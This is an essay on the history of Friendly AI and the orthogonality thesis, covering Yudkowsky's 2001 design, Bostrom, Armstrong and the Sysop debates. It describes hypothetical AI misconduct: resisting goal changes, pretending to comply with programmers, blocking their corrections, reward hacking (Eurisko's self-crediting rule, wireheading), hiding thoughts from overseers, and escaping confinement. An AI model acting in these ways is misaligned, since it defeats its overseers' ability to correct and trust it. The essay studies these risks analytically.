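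An old objection is that facts alone can't establish what ought to be done. Yudkowsky answered that one could equally prove that nothing exists, since every cause needs an earlier cause. He listed morality, consciousness and existence as problems too hard for human minds, which gave him another reason to want a superhuman mind.

Looking back, he thought he had treated value as a kind of stuff that outcomes contain. He had also assumed, without noticing, that an argument able to compel any mind whatever is the same thing as what people mean by "right". If no such argument exists, people still prefer not to be killed. The zero in the calculation is therefore wrong from their point of view. Suppose that in this case the superintelligence kills them, and call their loss *D*. The expected gain becomes:

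*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

Building the machine has positive expected value only if *p*, the probability of the gain, is greater than *D* / (*V* + *D*), where *V* is the size of the possible gain and *D* is the size of the possible loss. If the gain and loss are equally large, *p* must be above one half.

Yudkowsky noticed a version of this problem in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might want an AI to do particular things, such as not kill them, even if life was meaningless. He could have dismissed this concern, since if nothing is right, respecting people's preferences isn't particularly right either. But these people would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their preferences. He also thought that Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, would probably prefer not to die even if the universe was meaningless. So he began to work out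 a "fallback morality" that programmers could write into an AI in case superintelligences do not derive their motives from pure logic.

Friendly AI therefore began as a backup plan. The summary of *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, another essay in the series, describes the plan as a line of retreat that let Yudkowsky reconsider his ideas about morality slowly. When he published his Friendly AI design in 2001, he still did not think he knew whether there could be a superintelligence that would turn everything within its reach into paperclips. The objection says he took for granted that any superintelligence must be friendly. His design did not depend on that idea, but by his own account he had not yet given it up.

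Yudkowsky's break with his earlier view came from an unfinished science fiction story. Emil Gilliam had read a draft of Yudkowsky's on general intelligence and pointed out that his picture of AI looked much like his picture of the human mind. Yudkowsky had replied that a completely alien mind was probably too hard for people to design. But in the story he imagined a device that did not think, and instead forced a chosen outcome by constraining the events leading up to it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he explained that the device gave him a third case to compare with human intelligence and natural selection. All three steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and he called the general kind an optimization process. A superintelligence of this sort has a model that connects possible actions with outcomes, and a utility function that ranks the outcomes. He now saw that, with a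 suitable utility function, it would be "an optimizer that would steer the future anywhere".

He then reconsidered the AI he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. It would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". Presumably a machine waiting to learn the meaning of life has good reason to keep collecting things that would be useful whatever the answer is, and nothing would give it a reason to stop.

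*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates this realisation to late 2002. Yudkowsky wrote that even after he took up Friendly AI, he had not really believed it could fail. Now he decided to stop and say openly that he was not ready to write code. He admitted that he was unsure of the order of events and even the years, and that he could not bear to reread his old writing. One reader replied that, as far as he remembered, most of it had happened about a year earlier. The surviving documents support the outline better than the dates. The emails show him defending convergence in 1998, and by 2001 he was designing for the possibility that it would fail.

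### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom eventually developed his side of the 1998 exchange into a general claim, which he named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The name comes from a graph on which intelligence and goals are axes at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other.

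The argument depends on what intelligence is. Bostrom used the word to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any end, so skill at searching does not determine the end. He could imagine an artificial mind whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. He thought such a mind would be easier to make than one with human-like values. He allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

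Moral realists who believe that moral knowledge motivates have the most obvious reason to object to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Their objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom argued that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Its makers might also build it so differently from humans that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, yet still steered effectively towards a goal.

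He also considered the possibility that every *fully rational* agent understands the moral facts and acts on them. Even then, a machine might plan superbly without being fully rational. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with a normal concern for his future pain, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be very good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

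A realist may object that Bostrom wins by definition, since he leaves moral insight out of what he means by intelligence. The objection has some merit, because someone who thinks that true intelligence requires moral insight can say that no truly intelligent machine would be evil. But the fear was always about what a powerful machine might do, and a machine that can outplan all of humanity is dangerous whatever people call it. To defend the assumption that any superintelligence must be good, the realist has to show that nobody could build such a planner without also giving it moral insight and the will to follow it.

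Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, conceded in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because of goals such as "I want to be much less efficient!" He therefore set aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that consulting them would cripple the agent. For any other goal, he defended the claim that a highly intelligent agent with that goal *can exist*.

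Armstrong's argument starts from AIXI, a theoretical design that is better than any other agent at earning whatever reward its makers specify. No real computer could run it. But suppose an agent with AIXI's impossible resources had some goal G and tried to design a real-world machine that would pursue G effectively. If it could succeed, an intelligent real-world machine with goal G is possible. Anyone who says that no such machine can exist must say that this designer would fail. They must also say that a human society with huge resources would fail, even if it badly wanted to build the machine and had a million years to do it, and that no course of training or evolution could produce one. They must even say that a well-resourced society that badly wanted to achieve G itself could not do so. Armstrong thought this last claim contradicted everything known about human nature. It is hard to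 believe of cruel goals, since whole societies have pursued those with great efficiency.

For the AIs that people could actually build, Armstrong defended the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals, and did not claim to have proved the thesis itself. Part of his evidence was the range of human motives, from those of saints to those of serial killers. He argued that if people can build a human-level AI at all, they can probably build one with any goal that some human has had, for instance by copying that person's brain.

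### Built minds are not random minds

Some writers continued to defend convergence. Armstrong found the view "surprisingly common" and gave two examples. A. Kornai argued for it in 2013 using the work of the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who had tried to derive morality from the mere fact of being an agent. Gewirth reasoned that all agents need freedom and well-being to achieve anything, so they must claim a right to both. Since they claim it only because they are agents, they must grant the same right to every other agent or contradict themselves. The step from needing something to having a right to it is doubtful. A machine can need electricity, and work to secure it, without thinking that anybody owes it any. Even if a machine noticed a contradiction in its attitude to others, it might have no motive to resolve it.

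The other example is Waser, who argued in 2008 that certain moralities are attractors towards which any AI will drift if it starts under mild constraints. This is easier to believe but weaker than the original claim, because an AI that starts without the constraints may drift somewhere else.

Ben Goertzel, the AI developer from the Singularity debates, wanted to know which goals very intelligent minds are likely to have in practice. He did not defend the claim that intelligence guarantees goodness. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) complained that the orthogonality thesis is a strange thing to dwell on because it concerns only what is possible "in principle". By the laws of thermodynamics, he wrote, a person's head could in principle reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao,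 and nobody worries about that. He also doubted that intelligence has a single scale of levels, and suspected that some kinds of intelligence would be very bad at achieving some kinds of goals.

Some people at the Singularity Institute often argued that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. Goertzel agreed that friendly minds are probably a small fraction of the possible ones, but he made the good point that nobody will pick a mind at random. People will build the first ones, teach them and work with them, and later ones will develop from those. The fraction of possible minds that are friendly is therefore a poor guide to whether the ones people build will be.

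Armstrong had said much the same. He expected the first AIs to be built by a team with particular aims, probably choosing from a narrow range of possible goals. He thought the orthogonality thesis was mainly useful to designers as a warning that intelligence alone would not make an AI's goals good. Goertzel's argument gives no reason to ignore that warning. If AIs turn out well because of how people build and raise them, they may turn out badly when people do this poorly. Goertzel himself thought an AI with human-friendly goals would very likely lose them if it could modify itself freely. He denied only that anyone had shown disaster to be probable.

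The economist Bryan Caplan raised a similar doubt in 2016, after Yudkowsky gave him four statements about unfriendly AI and asked which he denied. Yudkowsky's version of the orthogonality thesis included the words "moral internalism is false", a stronger claim than Bostrom had needed. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but called this a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature, group or species is, including humanity. He said the premise that would matter is that AIs have a real chance of being *dangerously* un-nice. He found that plausible, but only because governments would make such AIs on purpose.

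Caplan was right that "not automatically" leaves the probability open, but his exception for governments is too narrow. He had just agreed with another of the four statements, which says that an AI does not have to hate people to hurt them, because a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips can use the atoms in their bodies. No government would set out to build that machine. If it ever exists, it will probably be because somebody tried to give an AI a harmless or useful goal and got it wrong, so the size of the danger depends largely on how hard it is to get the goal right.

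## Friendly AI as a design problem

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky said he thought programmer error was "nearly certain", so he wanted a design that could recover from mistakes people made in describing a machine's goal. He divided the work into content, acquisition and structure. An AI has the right content if it makes a particular decision correctly, acquisition if it can learn what is friendly, and structure if it *wants* to learn.

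He thought structure was the only part unique to Friendly AI, because any AI clever enough to be dangerous would already be good at learning. With a good enough structure, he thought, programmers who answered the AI's questions from gut feeling *might* produce the same AI as a team of experts. The document therefore gives the AI few rules. A summary on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes its subject as friendly goal systems "rather than the intelligence architecture or goal content".

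### Supergoals and subgoals

A supergoal is something the AI values for itself. A subgoal is something it values only because it predicts that it will lead to something else, as a person gets into a car in order to drive to work. An AI's subgoals therefore depend on its beliefs. If its goal is a wet sponge and it believes that fire makes sponges wet, it will set the sponge on fire. The goal is harmless, and the AI only needs to learn that fire doesn't make sponges wet.

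Yudkowsky illustrated the way value passes from one goal to another with some invented numbers. Suppose doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A has a desirability of 8.94. Doing A is better by 14.81. If some event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E is worth

0.83 × 14.81 ≈ 12.29

and it loses that value as soon as the AI learns that E doesn't lead to A after all.

In the 2001 design, Friendliness is the only supergoal, and the AI values everything else as a means to it. It improves itself because a more capable AI can do more good, as long as it stays Friendly. It looks after itself for a similar reason. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that breaks a toe while crossing a room. It would keep its weight off the toe, because a worse break would stop it from crossing other rooms to do something useful. He thought evolution had added selfishness to human minds, and that an AI would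 lack it unless somebody put it in.

In Yudkowsky's design, a plan has value to the AI only if it serves Friendliness, so the AI has no competing desires to resist. Ranking Friendliness above the AI's other goals would not achieve this. An AI that wanted power for its own sake, and wanted even more to be Friendly, would still have a reason to look for occasions when it could have both.

Ordinary rules can then have exceptions. A commercial AI might be 98% confident that doing what users ask is Friendly, but it would not value fulfilling requests for its own sake. When its programmers tell it about cases that turned out badly, it can look for what those cases have in common and perhaps conclude that it should not fulfil requests from Saddam Hussein.

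### When a subgoal displaces the supergoal

One of the failures people most often raised with Yudkowsky was what he called a "subgoal stomp". For example, somebody asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved in 2001. The AI turns the solar system into computers to work on the proof and kills everyone, including the person who wanted it.

If an AI whose supergoal is Friendliness adopts a plan that kills people, it has not looked far enough ahead to notice that the plan does so. The AI can't examine every consequence of every small decision, so Yudkowsky suggested quick checks to decide which actions deserve more thought, such as counting how many grams of matter an action will affect. He saw that these checks could miss harm spread across many small decisions. An AI that would never decide to damage its whole memory might do so through a million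 separate decisions, each affecting one small block.

The same disaster follows more directly if the programmers make the proof itself the supergoal, which Yudkowsky called "sheer gibbering stupidity". The programmers want a proof so that somebody can know the answer, and they don't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. If they copy only the wish for a proof into the machine, they leave out everything that limits the wish. Yudkowsky concluded that programmers should never turn one of their own subgoals into a supergoal for the AI. For example, they might be tempted to make self-improvement a supergoal if they want the AI to develop its abilities before it starts helping people. He advised them to explain to the AI instead that a more capable Friendly AI will be able to help more.

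It is a good rule, but it requires programmers to know which of their wishes are ends and which are means. Yudkowsky himself said the phrase "godawful mess" came to mind when he thought about human goals.

He was confident there would be warnings. He expected programmers to see a hundred innocent mistakes before one that damaged Friendliness, and dozens of obvious failures of Friendliness before one that nobody noticed. If subgoal stomps were a serious problem, small ones would turn up in the laboratory, so "we won't be blindsided by a Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". But he also described how a mistake could ruin the goal system when the AI was already clever enough to hide the problem but not yet clever enough to find and repair it. The programmers would have learned little from earlier mistakes, because the AI that made them could not yet hide anything.

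### Wireheading

An AI may also come to value the signal that it has succeeded instead of success itself, which is called wireheading. This had already happened on a small scale in Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program from the early 1980s, which gave each of its rules a score for usefulness. One rule's score quickly rose almost to the maximum of 999. Lenat found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. He stopped such tricks by protecting a small part of the code from changes by the rest of the program. Another rule classed all machine-made rules as terrible and fit for deletion, and it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

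Yudkowsky thought Lenat's solution would work for a young AI, but not for one meant eventually to understand and rewrite all of its own code. That AI needed a reason to leave the signal alone. Suppose it keeps a counter of the goals it has achieved and can set the counter to any number it likes. If it judges possible futures by the counter, it will set the number as high as it can, and may take apart whole solar systems to store larger numbers. If it judges them by its present supergoal, it will foresee a future in which the counter is enormous and nobody is getting any help, react with "Uh oh" and not "Oh boy!", as Yudkowsky wrote, and leave the counter alone.

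He distinguished three ways in which an AI might understand its own goal. They look similar, but lead to very different behaviour.

| The AI is trying to achieve | If it can rewrite its description of Friendliness | If the programmers correct the description |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever its file on Friendliness contains | It writes in something easy. | It prefers whichever version is easier. |
| Exactly what the present description says | It leaves the description alone. | It resists. |
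| The thing that the description is trying to describe | It leaves the description alone, since rewriting it would not change the thing. | It accepts, if it thinks the programmers know more about the thing. |

An AI that understands its goal in the last way treats its description of Friendliness as an approximation that may contain errors. It has no reason to distort that description and has good reason to listen to people who understand Friendliness better.

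### What the programmers wrote and what they meant

Yudkowsky called this arrangement "external reference semantics". The goal in the AI's memory is a hypothesis about what Friendliness is, and the programmers' statements are evidence about it.

He showed why it matters with four short comic scenes, in which a programmer tells an AI, "Love thy mommy and daddy." Each time, the AI takes this to mean that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In the first scene, the programmer protests, and the AI replies that changing its goal would mean fewer copies. In the second, the programmers have given the AI a higher goal of accepting corrections, but it decides that its real purpose must be to make the programmer satisfied with it, and offers to rewire his brain. In the third, it understands that it should do what a sane programmer would want and agrees at once to change its goal,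 but it has already "transformed the Midwest". In the last, it remembers that it has misunderstood goals before, and it asks first because a ten-second delay would do very little harm.

The brain-rewiring scene shows why it isn't enough to instruct the AI to obey corrections. If the AI treats the programmers' approval as the goal, it will find the easiest way to get their approval. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to accept corrections because it was unsure what its goal was.

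What people mean also covers cases they never mention. He imagined an AI that controls a city's traffic and learns its goal one vehicle at a time. The programmers tell it to send vehicle 4,383 to its destination at 40 miles an hour, then vehicle 4,384, and so on for thousands of vehicles. Before they get to vehicle 4,145, a falling refrigerator hits all the programmers. An AI that treated only their spoken words as its goal would have no instruction for that vehicle. An AI that considered why they had repeated the same instruction thousands of times would probably guess that they had a general rule in mind, and send the vehicle off at 40 miles an hour.

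Programmers who aren't sure why they think something is bad could label it for the AI as bad for uncertain reasons. The AI should then keep looking for a reason even if the one they gave turns out to be wrong. Yudkowsky warned them not to attach this label to everything that made them nervous, because a clever AI would work out that the labels reflected their nerves and give the labels less weight.

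### How uncertainty gives an AI a reason to accept correction

A small calculation shows how this is supposed to work. Suppose an instruction could mean either A or B, and the AI gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. It prepares to act on A, and the programmers object. It thinks there was a 0.05 chance that they would object if they had meant A, since people make mistakes, and a 0.9 chance that they would object if they had meant B. The two ways in which an objection could have come about have these probabilities:

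They meant A and objected: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045

They meant B and objected: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

The probability that they meant B is now

0.09 ÷ (0.045 + 0.09) = 2/3

The AI first thought B unlikely, but after one objection it considers B twice as likely as A. It should ask another question if it has time, but change course if it must choose now.

The AI also has a reason to let the programmers speak before it knows what they will say. If the right choice counts as 1 and the wrong choice as 0, cutting off their keyboard and acting on A has an expected value of 0.9. If the AI listens, it will choose correctly when the programmers meant A and stay silent (a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855) or meant B and object (0.09). The total is 0.945, so cutting off the keyboard would make the AI less likely to achieve its own goal.

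An AI that is certain its goal should be A gives B a probability of zero. No objection from the programmers can change that, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so the AI will conclude that they are making one of their occasional mistakes. If they try to change its goal to B, it will expect the change to turn certain success into certain failure, which gives it a reason to stop them.

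Yudkowsky made the same point with an AI that is certain of three supergoals and whose programmers want to delete one. The AI refuses because it predicts that its future self will serve all three of its present goals if it refuses, and only two if it agrees. He noted that it might give in if the programmers threatened to destroy it, but that it would do better, by its own standards, to pretend to give in if it thought the deception would work.

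In his own example of an AI that accepts correction, the evidence is much stronger. The AI is 90% sure that an action is Friendly, and it imagines 100,000 possible worlds. In 9,000 of them the action is unFriendly and the programmers say so. In only nine is the action Friendly while the programmers call it unFriendly. If the AI hears them call it unFriendly, the probability that they are right is

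9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 9) ≈ 99.9%

The result is far above two thirds mainly because this AI expects a mistaken objection in only 1 case in 10,000, compared with 1 in 20 for the other AI. So how readily an AI accepts correction depends on how much it trusts the people correcting it.

A young AI would get that trust from the programmers themselves, who tell it that they are reliable. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular, but pointed out that the AI could test the claim. If the programmers say they are 99% sure of each of a hundred statements, and only 95 are true, it should start reading their 99% as 95%. A deliberate lie would be much worse, because an AI that caught them lying about something basic would have reason to doubt everything else they had told it, including that they were trustworthy. If it came to believe that they would object equally often whatever they had meant, their objection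 would leave the probability of A at 0.9 and of B at 0.1. The method therefore works only if the programmers are honest with the AI.

The method has other weaknesses. If the programmers meant something the AI had never considered, their objections might move it from one wrong answer to another. Programmers might also attach a number to each goal, call it a probability, and raise or lower it by pressing a key, which would give the AI a reason to take control of the key. "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one," Yudkowsky wrote. The AI must regard the number as its estimate of something outside itself.

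The most serious weakness is that the AI may eventually have no reason to listen to its programmers. A superintelligence might understand them so well that it could predict everything they would say. If it knew they were going to object, it would already have taken the objection into account and would learn nothing from hearing it. Yudkowsky called this point the Bayesian boundary. He hoped that an AI beyond it would do what its programmers would have told it to do for good reasons. Perhaps it would, but uncertainty about its goal would no longer give it a reason to let them stop it. The programmers must therefore correct any serious mistake before then, or build an AI that will find the mistake by itself.

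### Causal validity

Correcting the AI's description of Friendliness would not help if the mistake lay in the design of the goal system. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to examine where its goals, and the code that contains them, had come from. He called this causal validity. Suppose someone means to type "friendly" but accidentally types "frqendly". Unless there is some reason to think the new word is better, they should correct the typo. An AI should treat accidents in its own making the same way. For example, if radiation flips a bit in its memory and gives it a new goal, it should discard that goal.

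The AI could learn this from simple cases. If a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling, the AI can infer that there was an intention behind the keystrokes and that something interfered with it. Later the programmer may correct a decision that she based on a false belief, and the AI can infer that her intentions also have causes, some better than others. Eventually the programmers might tell it, "We should never have given you causal validity semantics." Ideally, it would understand what they meant and redesign itself.

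The principle behind this is that "effects cannot have greater validity than their causes". But the AI's goals come from its programmers, whose values come partly from evolution, which had no values, and before evolution there was only physics. If nothing can be more valid than its cause, either no goal is valid or validity came from something that had none. Yudkowsky replied that a rule that invalidates every reason also invalidates the reason for following it, though he said he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

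His reply is a fair reason not to follow the rule all the way to the Big Bang, but it leaves open where to stop. He proposed that the AI judge each part of its philosophy by the rest, as people do when they think about their own principles. This would probably catch a single error, but if most of the AI's principles were wrong, it might throw out the one that was right.

Yudkowsky did not expect the argument to persuade every possible mind. Being made by humans would not make a machine care about what they had intended, so somebody had to build it to care. His view had changed a lot since 1998, when he thought a superintelligence would find the right goals by itself. But he still thought an objective morality might exist, and wanted the AI to be able to cope whether it did or not.

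### Ethical injunctions

People who leave for the airport half an hour early usually waste that time, but they do it because missing a flight is much worse. Yudkowsky called this kind of rule an injunction. An ethical injunction is stricter. It has no built-in exceptions, because someone who breaks it is more likely to be wrong than right to do so.

His main example was the rule that a young AI should never hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. Suppose it predicts that they would panic and rewrite it if they knew what it was thinking. They would probably be right to panic. The AI may feel sure that its case is special, but people have often felt sure of that, and most were mistaken. If such an AI were right five times in a hundred, concealment would be worthwhile only if each justified case did more than nineteen times as much good as each unjustified one did harm.

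A much wiser AI might one day have a good reason to conceal something, and would then need to know that it had outgrown the rule against concealment. But the rule exists to guard against thoughts like "I am now wise enough to ignore this." Yudkowsky suggested that the rule could lapse once the AI was far more intelligent than humans. He thought this was probably safe, because an AI would not share the human tendency to overestimate itself. The AI might still be wrong for other reasons.

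He also admitted that an AI might not care about the rule once it had stopped being Friendly, and might hardly need it before then. The rule was mainly useful because it let a Friendly AI help guard against what it might become. The AI could help its programmers build what he called a "poor man's flight recorder", which would log its thoughts in a form that people could read and the AI could not alter. If a later version decided to hide something, the recorder would log that decision before the AI could act on it.

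### Why a design counts against the objection

Yudkowsky's document on Friendly AI consists largely of ways to prevent an unfriendly superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the critics' charge that Friendly AI treats a friendly one as the only kind possible. He also stated the danger outright, writing that an unFriendly AI of more than human intelligence, loose on the internet, was "definitely a total loss for humanity". He thought that even one locked in a basement with only a text terminal probably was too.

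His most careful statement on the subject comes in a discussion of whether AIs will treat people well if people treat them well. He argued that an AI roughly equal to people has reason to cooperate with them whatever it wants, even if it wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake or exterminate humanity. It loses that reason once it is far more powerful than they are. Friendship that lasts beyond that point "would require advance support by Friendship programmers", unless evolution had supplied it.

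Elsewhere he sounds sure of success. He hoped to be able to look back and say, "We won this cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin." Of the world after a Friendly AI takes over, he wrote, "I expect that the result would be apotheosis." He also claimed that an AI with the right structure and enough content could correctly handle any moral problem that any human could, though he added that he had reached this conclusion only recently and that it was still very tentative.

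Yudkowsky wrote that if the programmers succeeded, the result would be "not a Friendly AI, but *the* Friendly AI". He hoped that there was only one way of being Friendly and that any competent team would arrive at it, though he did not think that every superintelligence would be friendly. He called a perfectly unique result an ideal and was prepared to accept something less. If two careful teams could build AIs with different goals, people would have good reason to care which team finished first. This worry returned in Hibbard's 2003 criticism and in the arguments over extrapolated volition.

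### Bostrom's case for a friendly top goal

In 1998 Bostrom urged people to build moral drives into superintelligences, and Yudkowsky told him this was the wrong answer. Five years later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom cited Yudkowsky in support of the view that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness.

Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might have no rivals and might be able to bring about almost any outcome it chose. Like Vinge, he thought it might talk its way out of confinement. What happened to everyone else would then depend largely on its goals, which would be up to its designers. He thought the benefits could be so large that even a tiny share would give each person a very long and very good life, so people should worry less about the exact division and more about making sure that nobody was left out.

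Bostrom described several ways that building a superintelligence could go wrong. The creators might build a machine that served only them. A well-meaning team might make a serious mistake in the goal system and produce a superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips, and it would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into factories. Bostrom made this example famous, though according to Mindplex, Sandberg and Yudkowsky both said in 2026 that they might have thought of it first. The machine might also create a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable to people now but has permanently lost something essential to a good human life.

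The false utopia is a hard case for Yudkowsky's method because his AI learns from its programmers' objections, and here the programmers would make the same mistake and so would not object. A suggestion of Bostrom's might help. People could ask the superintelligence how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence, and could ask it to work out what they really intended by a request.

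Those questions are useful only if the machine already wants to help. Bostrom recommended giving it an explicit goal structure with one clearly identified top goal, partly because a friendly machine would then have good reason to remain friendly. But he also said the paperclip machine would "resist with all its might" any attempt to change its goal. A clear, fixed top goal is therefore just as hard to change if it is the wrong one. Yudkowsky's design has an advantage here because an AI that is unsure what its goal means has a reason to let people correct it while they still can.

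Like the Singularity Institute, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could make nanotechnology safer. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of disaster is 20% from nanotechnology and 30% from superintelligence, and that a successful superintelligence removes the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the chance of survival is 70%. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both:

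0.8 × 0.7 = 56%

But people could use the extra time to make superintelligence safer. With these figures, waiting would be better if it reduced the risk from superintelligence to below 12.5%, because 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. Bostrom concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but they may not be able to do both if care takes years.

### The fate of the project

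Yudkowsky never built the AI he had described. In essays from 2008, he recalled deciding around the end of 2002 that he was not ready to write code. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

His prediction depends on how people build superintelligence, so it would not be quite fair either to reverse the old objection and accuse him of treating an *unfriendly* one as the only kind possible. According to Mindplex, he believes extinction will follow if people use the methods behind today's large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. He calls these models black boxes.

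His verdict on Friendly AI also comes from Mindplex's report of the January 2026 debate. The words "failed project" are a paraphrase by the report's author, who sides with More, says he belongs to the transhumanist camp, and describes himself as "firmly and unapologetically in the hardline pro-AI camp". Still, the verdict is consistent with the book and with the reason the report gives for it.

It also makes sense in terms of the 2001 design. Yudkowsky had warned programmers to plan for an AI whose thoughts they could not read, but he had assumed that they would write its goal system themselves, with Friendliness at the top and everything else below it. Developers of a language model train it instead of writing its goals, and then try to find out what it has learned. If they cannot locate its goal, they cannot make it hold that goal as an uncertain hypothesis, or check that all its other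 aims depend on that goal.

Other participants in the debate replied that language models are only tools for building the next kind of AI, which might be a "white box" that reasons openly like a scientist. If they are right, something like the 2001 design could become usable again, although somebody would still have to solve the problems Yudkowsky left open.

The report's author doubts that this will happen. He suspects that all sufficiently complex systems, including people, are black boxes to some degree, and suggests that humans and AIs should live together through trade and mutual concessions. People live together without reading each other's minds, but they are roughly equal in power. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that trade stops protecting the weaker side when the two sides are no longer roughly equal.

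## Whether there would be one superintelligence or many

Several superintelligences that arose at about the same time might be roughly evenly matched, even if people were no match for any of them. Each would then have to take the others into account. Yudkowsky's default forecast in 2001 was a single machine without rivals. Critics on the mailing lists argued with him about what that machine would do and whether something less alarming could take its place.

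### The Sysop and the singleton

A system operator, or sysop, runs a computer that many people share. If one user's program tries to overwrite another user's files, the computer blocks it and returns an error message. In the Sysop scenario, a Friendly superintelligence controls matter in much the same way. In June 2002 Yudkowsky compared it to giving people who point a gun at him an "API error", the reply a program gets when it requests something the system won't do. The gun would not fire, and nobody would go to prison for trying. Otherwise the Sysop would leave people alone.

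The singleton is a broader idea than the Sysop. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A Sysop would be a singleton, but so would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom also counts a civilisation whose members have come to share the same basic goals. Unlike a Sysop, which is Friendly by definition, a singleton can be good, bad or neutral.

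Whether there would be one superintelligence or many can therefore be a question about the number of minds or the number of powers. A million superintelligences that obeyed a common government would be many minds but one power. A single superintelligence would not be a singleton if it were too weak to overrule everyone else. Yudkowsky told Leitl in 2002 that a mind could be Friendly whether it was inferior, equal or superior to most others.

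### Earthweb

In September 2000 Alex Future Bokov, a member of the Extropians list, suggested that people could get the protection the Sysop would offer without building one. He called his alternative Earthweb, after a novel by Marc Stiegler. It would be a planetary network that used markets and reputations to combine the judgement of everyone connected to it. Bokov thought Earthweb would be easier to achieve than a superintelligence, would be friendly to human goals by definition, and might be enough to prevent a technological disaster.

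He treated making decisions and enforcing them as separate jobs. If all nanotechnology ran on one operating system, which he called a MatterOS, that system would carry out the orders of whoever was in charge. It could therefore enforce a decision made by markets as firmly as one made by a single AI.

Yudkowsky replied that Earthweb would be only as friendly as it was smart, and that humans can be very stupid about an emotional question when they first consider it. He expected the first version to produce "six billion people shouting their prejudices at top volume". He also denied that enforcement was a separate job. He argued that Bokov wanted programmers to secure the solar system when they could not yet make a secure sandbox, an enclosure meant to confine an untrusted program on an ordinary computer. He thought that only a superintelligence could be a MatterOS, and that if people built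 a weaker one, somebody would write a superintelligence that took it over.

His second point is more damaging. However wise Earthweb's decisions were, it would stay in charge only as long as it could stop everyone on the planet from building something smarter. He called it a "way-station" for that reason. He saw a case for using it to hold the world together until enhanced humans arrived, much as Leitl hoped to do by other means, but he thought that would fail too.

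Samantha Atkins answered that Earthweb could combine people with software agents that made fast decisions, and still understand human beings better than a machine built from scratch. Yudkowsky had called superintelligence "solid" by comparison with Earthweb. She asked how he could seriously say so when he had only a theory and good intentions, and nobody could know what would grow from the first program. She was right that he was comparing a working Sysop with a badly working Earthweb. She also disliked a small team developing its seed AI in private, where outsiders could not find its mistakes.

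Leitl doubted that a Sysop could be a single mind. That month, he asked how one mind could settle simultaneous events light-minutes or light-years apart. He also asked what would happen if the Sysop consisted of several nodes and the others rejected one node's decision.

Light takes about 8.3 minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth, which would seem like nearly 16 years to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person. A question and its answer would take twice as long. Parts of a Sysop that far apart would have to make most of their decisions without consulting each other. They could still act as one power if they all had the same goals and kept them.

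### "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked"

By the end of 2001, some Extropians were treating the Sysop as the goal of everyone who wanted a Singularity. Robert Bradbury described a future in which people could develop only as far as their overlords would allow. Damien Broderick tried gentler names for the machine, such as "custodian" and "steward", but still found the idea offensive.

Yudkowsky sent two replies to the Extropians list on 6 December, less than seven minutes apart. In one, he wrote in capitals that the Sysop scenario had nothing to do with Friendly AI, and called it one possible outcome of particular assumptions. He ended, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked." In the other, a copy of something he had already written for SL4, he said that the scenario was "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", and that the first Friendly superintelligence would decide whether the world needed a Sysop.

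He had found the scenario useful as an answer to the fear that enhanced minds could still be hostile to each other and might fight a war that destroyed everyone. A Sysop would prevent that war, so the problem had at least one solution. If such minds never threatened anybody, no Sysop would be necessary.

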